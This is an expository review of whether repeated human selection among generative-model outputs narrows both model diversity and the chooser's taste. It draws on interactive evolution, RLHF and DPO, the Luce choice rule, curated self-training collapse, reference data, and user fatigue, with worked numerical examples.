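# Repeated human choice among AI outputs: does it narrow both the model and the chooser's taste?

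## What would it mean for a model and a person's taste to narrow together?

Generative models are programs that produce images, text or sound, and people often steer them by choosing among their outputs. Suppose a person asks for a picture of a lighthouse and gets four. The person picks the one with a stormy sky, the next four are variations on it, and the person picks again. After ten rounds, every picture shows a stormy lighthouse, and the person seems happy with them. The system may have stopped making anything else, or the person may now like storms more than before. Both could be true, with each change reinforcing the other.

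The loop has four steps:

1. Generate: the system produces a set of candidates.
2. Show: some or all of them reach the chooser as a menu.
3. Choose: the chooser picks one or more.
4. Update: the system changes something, so that later candidates resemble the chosen ones.

The chooser is usually a person, though a second model can stand in for one. Taste means what the chooser would pick from a fixed, varied set of options. It can differ from what the chooser did pick, because the chooser could pick only from the options shown.

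Engineers have built this loop in two main ways, decades apart, and the big difference between them lies in the fourth step.

### Breeding pictures

In interactive evolution, a person picks the candidates that become parents of the next generation. The best-known early program is Biomorphs, which the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins describes a branching line drawing whose shape depended on nine numbers, called "genes". A parent sat in the middle of the screen, surrounded by fourteen offspring that each differed slightly because a gene had been raised or lowered a little. Clicking on one moved it to the middle, where it produced fourteen more. Over many generations, Dawkins bred drawings that looked like insects and flowers. The computer generates all the drawings through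 random changes, and the person only chooses among them. Bullock (2006) writes in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that the drawings come to reflect the user's taste over time.

Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, applied the method to much richer pictures. Each image came from a formula that computed a colour for every pixel, and mutation could rewrite, lengthen or shorten the formula, so the set of possible images had no fixed boundary. The user looked at a grid and chose one or two parents from a population of 20 to 40. Acceptable plant shapes took between 5 and 20 generations, and interesting images often took at least 10 to 40. The field then spread well beyond art. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on subjects as different as music and the fitting of hearing aids.

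Interactive evolution also works with a trained neural network. In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained image generators on shoes, faces and chairs. Each generator turns a list of 20 numbers into a picture. The user clicks on the pictures to keep, and the program mixes and mutates their lists. Two entirely random lists join the population of 20 each round to supply new features. The user's choices don't change the network's weights, the internal numbers set by training, so the generator is the same after the session as before.

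### Training on choices

Preference fine-tuning, which further trains a generative model on people's choices between its outputs, does change the model's weights. In 1991, Sims suggested a similar idea for future work. He proposed saving the choices people make over many evolutions and building a system that could learn from them what makes an image succeed, then generate other images with those qualities.

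The standard way to train a model on people's choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score for how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents this as a way to reach the same end without reinforcement learning. Preference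 fine-tuning is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training, and Lambert describes its effect as largely stylistic.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that collects people's choices between AI images as training data. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. The app generates the new image from the same prompt, not from the winning image. Researchers update a model later, by training it on all users' pooled choices. When the paper appeared, the app had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users, or roughly 150 per user. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning image generators with DPO, uses a later release of the dataset with 851,293 pairs.

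One person using Biomorphs steers the entire population of biomorphs for one session. An average Pick-a-Pic user supplies only about 1/6,000 of a dataset, but that dataset may alter a model for everyone who uses it, including people who contributed no choices. So when a model is shared, the people whose choices narrow it need not be the ones whose taste might shift in response.

### A rule for choices

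Saying anything exact about narrowing requires some rule for how people choose. The usual one is the Luce choice rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who set out its underlying axiom in 1959. Give each option *i* on the menu a value *v*; the chance of picking it is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Suppose a person values a stormy lighthouse at 2, a sunny one at 1 and a foggy one at 0. The exponentials of these values are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, shows that the person picks the stormy one 67% of the time, the sunny one 24% and the foggy one 9%. Without the foggy one, the person picks the stormy one over the sunny one 73% of the time. With only two options, the rule is called the Bradley-Terry model, which Kirstain and colleagues used to train a scoring function on their users' clicks. Economists call the general rule multinomial logit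 (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*).

Under this rule, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. The odds of choosing the storm over the sun are 2.72 to 1 whether or not the fog is also offered. Real people break this rule. According to the blog Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple theory and left out the effects of similarity and context. That omission matters here because a loop that keeps making more of the same produces menus full of similar options.

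### Four things that can narrow

"Narrowing" can refer to at least four quantities, and they can move separately.

Narrowing can mean that a single model's outputs become less varied, so that a hundred requests for a lighthouse produce similar pictures. It can also mean that different models start giving the same answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research finding that repeated samples from one language model settle on the same ideas and that independently trained models give similar responses. But the first kind of narrowing can occur without the second. A thousand models, each tuned to a different person, could all be narrow while differing greatly from each other.

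In *Genetic Images*, an installation described in Sims (1993), visitors stood in front of their favourite images among 16 screens, and the offspring of those images replaced the rest. Picking one image out of 16 five times allows 16⁵ possible paths, a little over a million, and Sims reports that users with different tastes usually ended up with very different results. The images can therefore converge on one style within a session while the results across sessions remain varied.

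The other two quantities describe people's tastes. One is how wide a range of things a person likes, and the other is how much people's tastes differ from each other. If one person comes to like only storms and a neighbour only sunshine, each person's taste has narrowed, but their tastes differ more than before.

There is decent evidence that people's tastes differ enough to matter. In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users a personal list of weights over 50 visual dimensions, using the Bradley-Terry model to fit the weights to that user's past choices. The personal weights correctly predicted about 77% of new choices, while a universal set predicted at most 69%. The image generator stays frozen, so each user's choices update only that user's list. A system that trains one model on everyone's pooled choices doesn't keep these individual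 descriptions.

### A narrow record is weak evidence of a narrow taste

In the earlier example, a person who values storm, sun and fog at 2, 1 and 0 picks the storm 67% of the time under the Luce rule. If the system adds a second stormy lighthouse, just as good as the first, the person picks a storm 80% of the time and the sun's share drops from 24% to 15%, even though the person's taste hasn't changed. A real chooser might treat the two storms as a single option, in which case the increase would be smaller. But if the next menu holds only storms, the person will pick a storm every time under any choice rule, and the log of choices will look like an extreme preference for storms.

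Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated such a case with recommendation systems in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. Each simulated user had a fixed favourite point on a scale of genres. In each round, the user consumed the item that looked best, based on its apparent quality, its distance from the favourite point and a signal from the recommender. Recommendations built on past consumption pulled users' average consumption closer together, towards the same blockbusters, while the spread of genres within each user's own consumption barely changed. Anyone who inferred users' tastes from the consumption data would have concluded that they were converging, even though the simulation held them fixed.

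*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) finds that users can also consume a narrow range of items without recommendations, even though people blame algorithms for this pattern. It also finds that recommendations can sometimes broaden the range. A narrow record of choices may therefore come from having fewer options, from a taste that was always narrow, or from a taste that has changed, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

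A test outside the loop could separate these by comparing the person's picks from the same varied menu before and after the rounds of choosing. If the odds of picking storm over sun change, and they don't change in a control group who did no choosing in between, that is preference drift, a change in taste over repeated choosing or exposure. Ordinary training data rarely allows this comparison, because the menus keep changing and each person sees only a small fraction of the possible ones. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on the labeller's own preferences among the field's open questions.

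### When narrowing is what the person wanted

Sometimes a loop should narrow. Bontrager and colleagues asked 16 volunteers to recreate a particular shoe by breeding images for at least ten generations. Many succeeded within a few generations, then spent the remaining rounds looking at essentially the same shoe. Sims distinguishes users like these, who have a goal and select whatever is closer to it, from users who follow whatever looks interesting with no destination in mind. A screen of identical shoes would leave the second kind of user with nothing new to explore.

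How much a model's outputs should vary also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests to language models into eight types. A model should give the same answer every time to a question with one correct answer, but it shouldn't tell the same riddle every time. People can want both consistency and variety even within one task. Dhingra observes that in open-ended conversation, different users should get different treatment, but each user expects consistency.

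Narrowing becomes a loss when options that someone would have accepted, or would have liked on seeing them, can no longer appear. In a model, this is called mode collapse, where outputs concentrate on a few types even though others would be acceptable. A person's taste can also narrow in a good way, as when they learn to tell a fine depiction of a lighthouse from a dull one. It is worrying, however, if they stop liking fog in these depictions because the model no longer includes it.

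It matters a lot how easily people can undo the narrowing. Visitors to Genetic Images could ask the computer to start over, or bring back earlier favourites and continue from those, so they lost only a few minutes if they reached a dead end. Later websites such as Picbreeder made that kind of return central to their design. The user of a fine-tuned model can't reset its weights. They may still be able to bring fog back by typing "in fog", but only if they already have fog in mind.

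### Measuring variety

Researchers who report that a model has become less diverse are usually relying on one of three kinds of measure.

The most common measure of diversity uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts or images so that similar items get similar lists. Diversity is the average distance between pairs of outputs. These distances may not match the differences a user sees. Jain and colleagues had people label 105 pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not, and embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority label, compared with 0.63 for differences in vocabulary. On questions with a single correct answer, the correlation for embeddings fell to 0.43.

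A second approach counts distinct types, such as how many of a hundred stories are really different. This is closer to what people care about, but it requires deciding what makes two outputs the same type. For large samples, a trained classifier does this. The one Jain and colleagues tested had a correlation of only 0.60 with human judgment overall, and 0.13 on prompts with many correct answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country. Language models with a task-specific definition of "different" did far better, at 0.90 or above.

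Unlike a count of types, entropy takes account of how often each type appears. If four types of lighthouse turn up equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If one type makes up 97% of the outputs and the other three make up 1% each, the count is still four, but the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. With language models, researchers often compute entropy over the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead, because the model supplies those probabilities directly. This measures variation in wording, which can be high even when the content stays the same. Dhingra cites work showing that stories from language models repeat the same plot elements in different words.

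## Does repeated selection reduce variety even when taste stays fixed?

Repeated selection reduces variety if the model is retrained only on the chosen outputs, and even a slight, fixed preference is enough. Suppose an image generator draws lighthouses in two styles, stormy and sunny, and a share *p* of its pictures are stormy. A person repeatedly sees two random pictures and picks one. When the styles differ, the person picks the stormy one with a fixed probability *q*. Developers then retrain the generator on the chosen pictures, and it reproduces their proportions exactly.

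A winning picture can be stormy for two reasons. Either both pictures were stormy, which has probability *p*², or the pair was mixed, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the person picked the storm. The new share of storms is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p\,[\,p + 2q(1-p)\,]$$

If a person picks the storm in 60% of mixed pairs, the share of storms rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and then 65% over the first three rounds. It reaches about 89% after ten rounds and 99% after twenty. By the tenth round, the entropy of the styles has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.5. The person would still pick the sun in four out of ten mixed pairs, but only one pair in five is now mixed, and nearly all the others show two storms.

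Rearranging the formula gives the change per round:

$$p' - p = (2q-1)\,p\,(1-p)$$

The generator's mix of styles stays the same from round to round only when the person has no preference (*q* = 0.5) or when one style has disappeared. A weaker preference leads to the same result more slowly. If the person picks the storm 51% of the time, the generator takes about 105 rounds to reach 89% storms.

### The general theorem

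In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for any number of styles and any menu size. The real loop they had in mind involves Midjourney, an image service that offers four pictures per prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

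In their model, a generator produces *K* candidates, a chooser picks one by the Luce rule, and the next generator learns from the picks. With two styles and *K* = 2, this gives the formula above. The theorem assumes that all choosers share one fixed set of values, that there is a highest value, and that the first generator already produces some outputs close to it. It also assumes that each generator learns the distribution of picks perfectly. Writing *v* for an output's value, which the paper calls its reward, the average of $e^{v}$ then grows every round by at least a certain amount:

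$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{v}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{v}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{v}]}{e^{v_{\max}}}$$

The guaranteed gain in average value is proportional to the variance in value, so the loop can improve quickly while outputs differ a lot. In the long run, the average converges to its maximum and the variance to zero.

Outputs can still vary when there is no variance in their value, because people may like different kinds equally. Suppose the first generator makes 30% storms, 10% snow scenes and 60% suns, and people like storms and snow exactly the same amount but like suns less. Repeated selection eliminates the suns and leaves 75% storms and 25% snow, the same three-to-one ratio as at the start. But exact ties are probably rare in real taste, and repeated selection compounds any small gap, as shown above.

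Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each round, their generator produced 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, using an image classifier in place of a human chooser. When they favoured images that looked like airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. They then favoured any image that the classifier could label confidently, whatever its class. The class proportions still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A person who only wants "clear" pictures could therefore narrow the subject matter without meaning to.

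### Menu size and disagreement

When everyone has the same taste, larger menus speed up the narrowing. No output's share can grow more than *K*-fold in a round, which limits how fast small menus can narrow the outputs. With very large menus, each round multiplies the odds of a storm by the chooser's odds, here 1.5. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* such rounds produce the same distribution as a single run of RLHF whose penalty for leaving the starting model has strength 1/*t*.

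The effect of menu size reverses when people disagree. Suppose 60% of choosers always pick a storm if they can and the other 40% always pick a sun. With menus of two, people choose the storm from 60% of mixed pairs. That is the same *q* as before, so storms take over at the same rate. On larger menus, both groups usually find what they want.

| Pictures per menu | Everyone prefers storms 60/40: share of storms after ten rounds | 60% insist on storms, 40% on suns: share of storms in the long run |
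|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 96% | 68% |
| Very many | 98% | 60% |

The minority's style can recover from a tiny share *s* only if the minority makes enough of the choices. A menu of *K* pictures includes one in that style with probability of about *Ks*. If the minority makes a fraction *m* of all choices, the style's next share is about *mKs*, which is larger than *s* only if *m* is greater than 1/*K*. With menus of four, the minority needs to make more than a quarter of the choices.

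The last row of the table matches a theorem in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026). In the theorem, two groups with fixed and very different preferences choose from very large menus. The generator settles into a mixture in which each group's favourites make up a share roughly equal to that group's share of the choices. In the paper's simulations, the generator collapses towards a compromise instead if the two groups' favourites are close together.

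Their image experiments are less encouraging for minority preferences. They ran the CIFAR-10 loop for 25 rounds with two favoured classes and measured the entropy of the classes using natural logarithms, so an even spread over all ten classes scores 2.30. The entropy was 1.10 when choices were split 50/50 between the two preferences, 0.79 at 60/40 and 0.04 at 70/30, about the same as with a single preference (0.03). A stable 70/30 mixture of two classes would have scored 0.61, so the class favoured in 30% of the choices had almost disappeared from the output. The limited menu size may be part of the reason. Adding more equally weighted preferences raised the entropy, which reached 1.69 with five.

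### What reference data does

Reference data is data from outside the loop, such as human-made work, that developers mix into each round of training. Suppose it makes up half of the data and is itself half storms and half suns. The update becomes

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,[\,p + 2q(1-p)\,]$$

With *q* = 0.6, the share of storms now settles at about 55%, because at that point the reference data lowers it each round by as much as the choices raise it. Reference data can also undo earlier narrowing. A generator that has reached 99% storms falls to about 57% within four rounds.

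Smaller amounts of reference data preserve less variety. If it makes up 10% of the data, storms settle at 79%, and at 1% they settle at 98%. Suns never vanish in either case, but at 1% a user would hardly ever see one. Reference data also protects only what it contains, so a set with no foggy lighthouses won't stop fog from disappearing.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, this mixed loop keeps the average of $e^{v}$ above its level in the reference data, so choosers still get something closer to what they like. They also prove that if the picks make up less than 1/*K* of the training data, there is a fixed limit on how far the generator can drift from the reference data. The proof requires this strict condition (under a quarter for menus of four), but a loop can stay stable without meeting it. In their confidence experiment, training on data that was two thirds real images kept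 the ten classes roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the convergence result to choosers with differing preferences, assuming very large menus.

### Losing variety by chance

Variety can fall even if nobody prefers anything. Suppose a program starts with 15 pictures and makes each of the next 15 by copying one of them at random, without changes. By luck, some pictures are copied several times and others not at all. A style disappears for good when none of its pictures is copied.

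Diversity here is the chance that two pictures drawn at random from the population, with replacement, differ in style. In the new generation, the two draws pick the same picture one time in 15, so they can't differ. Otherwise they pick copies of two independently chosen parents, which differ as often as two draws from the old generation. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, 14/15 of the diversity. After 20 generations, (14/15)²⁰, or about 25%, remains. Biologists call this process genetic drift.

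When *N* parents are picked at random, each generation keeps 1 − 1/*N* of the diversity. In interactive evolution, the user of a program like Sims's picks one or two parents. With two, even random picking would halve the diversity each generation, so such programs depend on mutation for new variety. A training set of 2,500 images would lose less than 1% in 20 rounds, but rare styles are still at risk. If one output in 2,500 is a foggy lighthouse, a random set of 2,500 contains no foggy lighthouses about 37% of the time.

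Chance and a shared preference both narrow the population within each run. A shared preference takes every run to the same style, while chance takes different runs to different styles.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, ran a loop with no human selection. They trained a small language model on 10,000 logical expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not ( True and False )". They then had it generate 10,000 more, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated this for up to 50 generations. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, divided by the length of the longer one. This measure fell steeply from the start, while the number of distinct expressions held steady for about ten generations before dropping. By generation 21, the model produced fewer than ten distinct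 expressions, and by generation 39 only one.

Chance alone can't explain a collapse this fast. With 10,000 samples per generation, random copying would remove only about 0.4% of the diversity in 39 generations. A likelier cause is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The temperature used was 0.8, which turns a 60/40 split between two tokens into 62/38. If each new model learned the split exactly, it would reach 98/2 after ten generations. The effect is similar to that of a person repeatedly choosing whatever is already common. Errors in learning may also have contributed.

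Chance seemed to affect which expressions won. Briesch and colleagues started five runs from an equal mix of true and false expressions. Within ten generations, one run moved quickly to all true and another to all false. A third moved slowly towards true, and the other two stayed evenly mixed.

Briesch and colleagues also tried keeping all the old data and adding to it each generation. When none or 1% of the additions were fresh, diversity fell by about 36% over 50 generations. With 10% fresh data it fell by 22%, and with 25% it fell by 11%. They expect every version of the loop to reach zero diversity eventually. That seems wrong for the versions that keep adding fresh data, since a fixed share of the training set stays varied. Fifty generations are also too few to show where the decline ends.

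### How the same choices can preserve a 60/40 split

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, by Sanborn and Griffiths, describes a method of pairwise choice that doesn't eliminate the less popular option. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that step from item to item so that the time spent on each item is proportional to some quantity of interest. In this version, a person sees the current item next to a proposal, which is a random variation on it. The person picks one, and that becomes the current item. The result is the list of current items from every step.

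Go back to the person who picks the storm 60% of the time, and suppose that the proposal always has the other style. From a sunny picture, the chain moves to a storm with probability 0.6. From a stormy one, it moves to a sun with probability 0.4. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance:

$$\pi_{\text{storm}} \times 0.4 = \pi_{\text{sun}} \times 0.6$$

Here π is the share of steps the chain takes in each style, and the solution is 60% storms and 40% suns. With more than two items, the chain visits each one in proportion to $e^{v}$.

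This result requires the person to follow the Luce rule with fixed values. Proposals must also be symmetric, meaning the program is as likely to propose B when A is current as A when B is current. The chain must be able to reach every item and run long enough to do so. Real choosers are often more consistent than the basic rule implies. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for this with an exponent γ, which makes visits proportional to $e^{\gamma v}$. With γ = 2, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31 and then stays at that level.

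The two procedures differ in how earlier picks affect later menus. When developers retrain a generator on the winners, a popular style appears on more menus, and the person's preference then raises its share again. With very large menus, the odds of a storm rise from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, then about 3.4. In the chain, the rule for making proposals never changes. The program is as likely to propose a sun from a storm at step 1,000 as at step 1, so the odds stay at 1.5.

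In their main experiment, Sanborn and Griffiths taught people to recognise fish from an imaginary fish farm, whose heights clustered around an average. The participants then judged which fish in each pair came from the farm. Each person's choices drove three chains that started at different heights. Among the 40 people in the analysis, the average heights matched the training well, but the spread tended to be too large rather than too small. The researchers suggest that imprecise perception or less consistent choosing (γ below 1) may explain the extra spread.

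Participants judged whether fish belonged to a category, not whether they liked them, so the experiment supports the mathematics more than any claim about taste. The researchers excluded eight of the original 50 participants because their chains had never crossed, a sign that the chains hadn't run long enough, even though the fish varied in only one dimension. Pictures vary in many, so a person who starts among storms might never reach the suns in one sitting, and the list would then look narrow for lack of time. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli*, adapted the method to existing databases of images and texts.

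A program like Biomorphs is fairly close to such a chain because it makes small random changes that can go in either direction. If it showed the current drawing beside a single mutant and saved the user's choice each time, the saved collection could reflect the range of the user's taste. A user who keeps only the final drawing loses that information.

### When several models share the loop

The results so far concern one model that learns from its own outputs, but models on the internet also learn from each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on a mixture of real data and both models' outputs, including outputs that people have picked. Adding more picks can backfire by lowering the average reward that a model gets from its own users. This reward measures how much people like the outputs, and the study doesn't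 measure variety.

In the main experiment, one image generator's simulated users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each round's training data was half real images and half picks. The researchers then gave the warm generator 2,000 extra picks per round on top of its usual 8,000 training images. The extra picks raised its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator. They lowered it in a setting with a larger share, because more of the added data favoured cool colours. The cool generator's reward could also fall close to zero or below when 40% or more of its synthetic data came from the warm one.

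Zhang and colleagues also argue that curation can backfire when the picks themselves push in a good direction. In their simulations of two models that learn from each other and settle, extra curation of one model reduced the other's reward when the two were strongly linked. Their algebraic example is weaker evidence because it describes a balance point that the loop wouldn't reach. In the example, one model writes captions and the other makes images. The picked captions add 1 unit of a feature that users value and remove 1 unit of a second feature. The exchange between the models turns each unit lost in the second feature into a loss of 1.5 in the first, for a net effect of −0.5. But with the numbers given, one component of the error grows about 1.6-fold with each full exchange, so repeated retraining moves away from the balance point.

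Real data can stabilise training here too. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models train on a large enough share of it, the pair converges to a single stable point, but the proof's assumptions are hard to check for large neural networks.

The closest evidence on variety comes from *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' generated outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025), which studies language models that train on each other's outputs without any human selection. This training exposed the models to concepts missing from their original data, but it also made their performance on shared tasks more alike. A single model can therefore gain range while the differences between models shrink.

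## What did interactive evolution find about fatigue and convergence?

A computer can retrain a generator for a thousand rounds, but a person who has to look at every candidate will give up long before that. Researchers in interactive evolution call this user fatigue, meaning a decline in the chooser's attention, consistency or willingness to continue. Several of the many remedies they have tried also make the population narrow faster.

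### Small populations and short sessions

A population of pictures can be no larger than the number that fit on a screen, and a population of sounds or films, which people take in one after another, no larger than the number a user can remember. Fatigue limits how many generations the user will sit through, and Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues point out in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that evolutionary programs usually run large populations for hundreds of generations when a formula does the scoring instead of a person.

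At 20 pictures per screen, a normal session covers only 200 to 400 pictures, which may not be enough to find anything good. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe a user who needed 40 generations to get from a random start to a compelling landscape. They warn that someone who sees nothing appealing in the first 10 or 20 generations may lose interest.

Ten to twenty rounds are still enough to narrow a population a lot. Under random copying, a population of 10 keeps about 12% of its diversity after 20 generations, while a population of 100 keeps 82%. A preference also narrows a population quickly. In the earlier lighthouse example, a 60/40 preference produced 89% storms after ten rounds. Real programs counter this with mutation, but designers also have a reason to make their programs converge, because a user who will leave after 15 rounds needs to see progress quickly.

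### How fatigue changes choices

When a tired user stops early, the session's result is whatever the population has reached by then. Fatigue can also affect the choices of users who continue.

Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, looked for this in nine people with 2 to 17 years of software development experience. Their program sorted the parts of an existing software system into components. It scored up to 24,000 designs by formula and paused three times to show the participant three designs each time. Each participant judged only nine designs, in a session of at most an hour.

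Afterwards, the participants rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 8 (completely agree). On average, they gave 5.13 to the statement that they had paid more attention at the beginning and 3.44 to the statement that the session took too long. So people may lose attention before they feel that a session is too long. The participants also spent less time on each design as the session progressed. Ramírez and colleagues think they were becoming less interested in exploring alternatives, but also better at reading the display. Timings alone can't distinguish boredom from practice, and 5.13 is only slightly above the midpoint of 4.5, so this is fairly weak evidence of fatigue.

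A user's choices can also become inconsistent, even before fatigue sets in, because both the user's goal and their sense of how close a candidate comes to it keep shifting. Takagi cites simulations, based on measured variation in real people's judgments, in which these fluctuations made little difference to the search.

How inconsistent choices affect variety depends on the size of the population. If fatigue weakens a user's preference from 60/40 to 55/45, that preference narrows a large population half as fast. But in a program where the user picks just two parents, even random picks halve the diversity in each generation, so a tired user still narrows the population, but towards an arbitrary style instead of a favourite one.

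### Converging sooner

One remedy is to finish the search before the user gets tired. *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Pei and Takagi, 2018) describes a method that fits a smooth surface with a single peak to the user's scores for different parameter settings. The program then calculates the settings at the peak and puts a candidate with those settings into the next generation in place of the worst one.

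This takes up only one place in the population, but it assumes that the user has one favourite region. Someone who loves both storms and snow has two, and a single peak fitted to both might fall between them, on sleet, which the person doesn't want. Pei and Takagi themselves recommend giving simulated users several peaks, and their example has four. They advise testing algorithms on simulated users because real people's evaluations aren't repeatable, so work on faster convergence often involves no human.

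Whether faster convergence does harm depends on the task. A witness reconstructing a suspect's face wants to end up with one face. Takagi contrasts this with looking for the next model of a Toyota Camry, where the aim is to find several different cars that give a similar impression. Converging quickly on one answer would suit the witness but leave the car designer with too few options.

### Showing nine candidates out of a hundred

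Another remedy is to keep a large population and show the user only a small part of it. Quiroz and colleagues tested this on a deliberately simple problem with a simulated user. Each candidate was a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the user always wanted as many ones as possible. The program held 100 strings, showed nine, and let the user pick one. It then scored all 100 by how many positions matched the pick, and bred the next generation from the high scorers.

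A random string has 50 ones on average. After 20 picks, the best string had about 70, averaged over 30 runs. A standard program with a population of ten did about as well, but its user had to evaluate all ten strings in each of 20 generations, or 200 evaluations. Showing a subset therefore cut the user's work tenfold.

The larger population loses less variety by chance, but the scoring rule also reduces it. Every string gets credit for resembling the latest pick, so a string of all ones, the best possible, scores worse than a mediocre string that is close to the pick. In the lighthouse example, once a person has picked a stormy picture, a sunny one they would have loved gets a low score because it isn't stormy.

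The program can save the user more effort by breeding several generations between picks and scoring them all against the same pick. With five or ten generations per pick, the best string reached 75 to 79 ones. With twenty, the version that showed its top nine strings fell to 74.6. Quiroz and colleagues warn that waiting too long between picks can make the population converge prematurely. They didn't measure diversity, but they mention that individual sessions usually converge to a single solution.

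The choice of which nine to show matters most when the user is inconsistent. The researchers simulated inconsistency by adding random noise to the number of ones the user perceived, so the user sometimes picked the second- or third-best string. The table gives the average number of ones in the best string, with five generations between picks.

| Strings shown | No noise | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Noise of 5 |
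|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine with the highest scores | 76.3 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 60.4 |
| Nine at random | 77.2 | 75.3 | 72.2 | 64.8 |
| Nine chosen to be different | 77.1 | 76.2 | 72.3 | 65.2 |

The noise is given as a standard deviation. The number of ones in random strings of this length has a standard deviation of 5, so in the last column the user's early choices depend as much on noise as on the strings. With milder noise, a menu of the highest scorers does clearly worse than the other two menus. After one bad pick, it fills with similar strings, and the user has little chance to correct the mistake. A varied menu therefore helps even a user who only wants one good result.

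Ramírez and colleagues had a program pause to show people three designs, two chosen to differ from each other in their formula scores and one to match the preferences the person had already expressed. Sessions with people ended with 11.6 designs on average, compared with 8.4 when the program ran alone. That isn't clear evidence of more variety, because the program always kept designs that a user had saved, and the designs were spread out about as evenly in both cases. Variety in size did shrink, because many participants asked for designs with four components and the program quickly discarded designs of other sizes.

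### Letting a model choose

A program can also train a model on the user's judgments of the early generations, then use the model's predictions in place of some or all of the later judgments. Sixteen of the papers in Takagi's survey were about predicting users' scores. Since fatigue doesn't limit how many candidates the model can score, the program can go back to large populations and long runs.

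The model has few judgments to learn from, and Pei and Takagi note that a neural network trained on so little data will be inaccurate. It may overfit, meaning that it learns coincidences in its examples along with the real pattern. Suppose a person picks three stormy lighthouses, all of which happen to have the tower on the left. The model may learn to favour towers on the left. If it then runs for a hundred generations without supervision, every picture may have its tower on the left before the person sees another menu.

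Retraining on the latest choices may not fix this. If the recent menus contained only storms, the choices from them can't show whether the person would like fog. The scoring rule of Quiroz and colleagues is an extreme case because it is in effect a model of the user based on one choice. Fatigue is useful here because the narrowing stops when a person quits after 15 generations, whereas a slightly inaccurate model of their taste can continue it indefinitely.

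Some programs make up for the shortage of data by using models of earlier users. Pei and Takagi describe a system that compares a new user's first scores with stored models of past users and uses the closest one until it has enough data to build a model of the new user. Quiroz and colleagues report that an earlier test found this approach effective in the early generations, especially when the new user's judgments resembled those of other users. They add that it can be a hindrance when preferences vary. It could also make different people's results more alike, because each new user starts with a model of someone else's taste.

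### Searching inside a trained generator

Users also waste effort on candidates that nobody would want. Secretan and colleagues point out that nearly all possible 500 by 400 pixel pictures look like static, so a search through random pixels would exhaust anyone. Deep Interactive Evolution avoids this problem because its trained generators produce only shoes, faces or chairs.

The 16 volunteers who recreated a shoe also recreated a face of their own choice. They then looked through shuffled sets of the pictures they had selected along the way and chose the best shoe and the best face. On average, the best shoe came from 56% of the way through the session and the best face from 79%, a statistically significant difference. Because the shoe search had converged early, Bontrager and colleagues regard the choice of best shoe as mostly a random guess between very similar pictures. The faces were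 still improving, but most volunteers stopped near the ten generations they had been asked for, so we can't tell from this trial how much more the faces would have improved or when the volunteers would have tired. The volunteers rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces.

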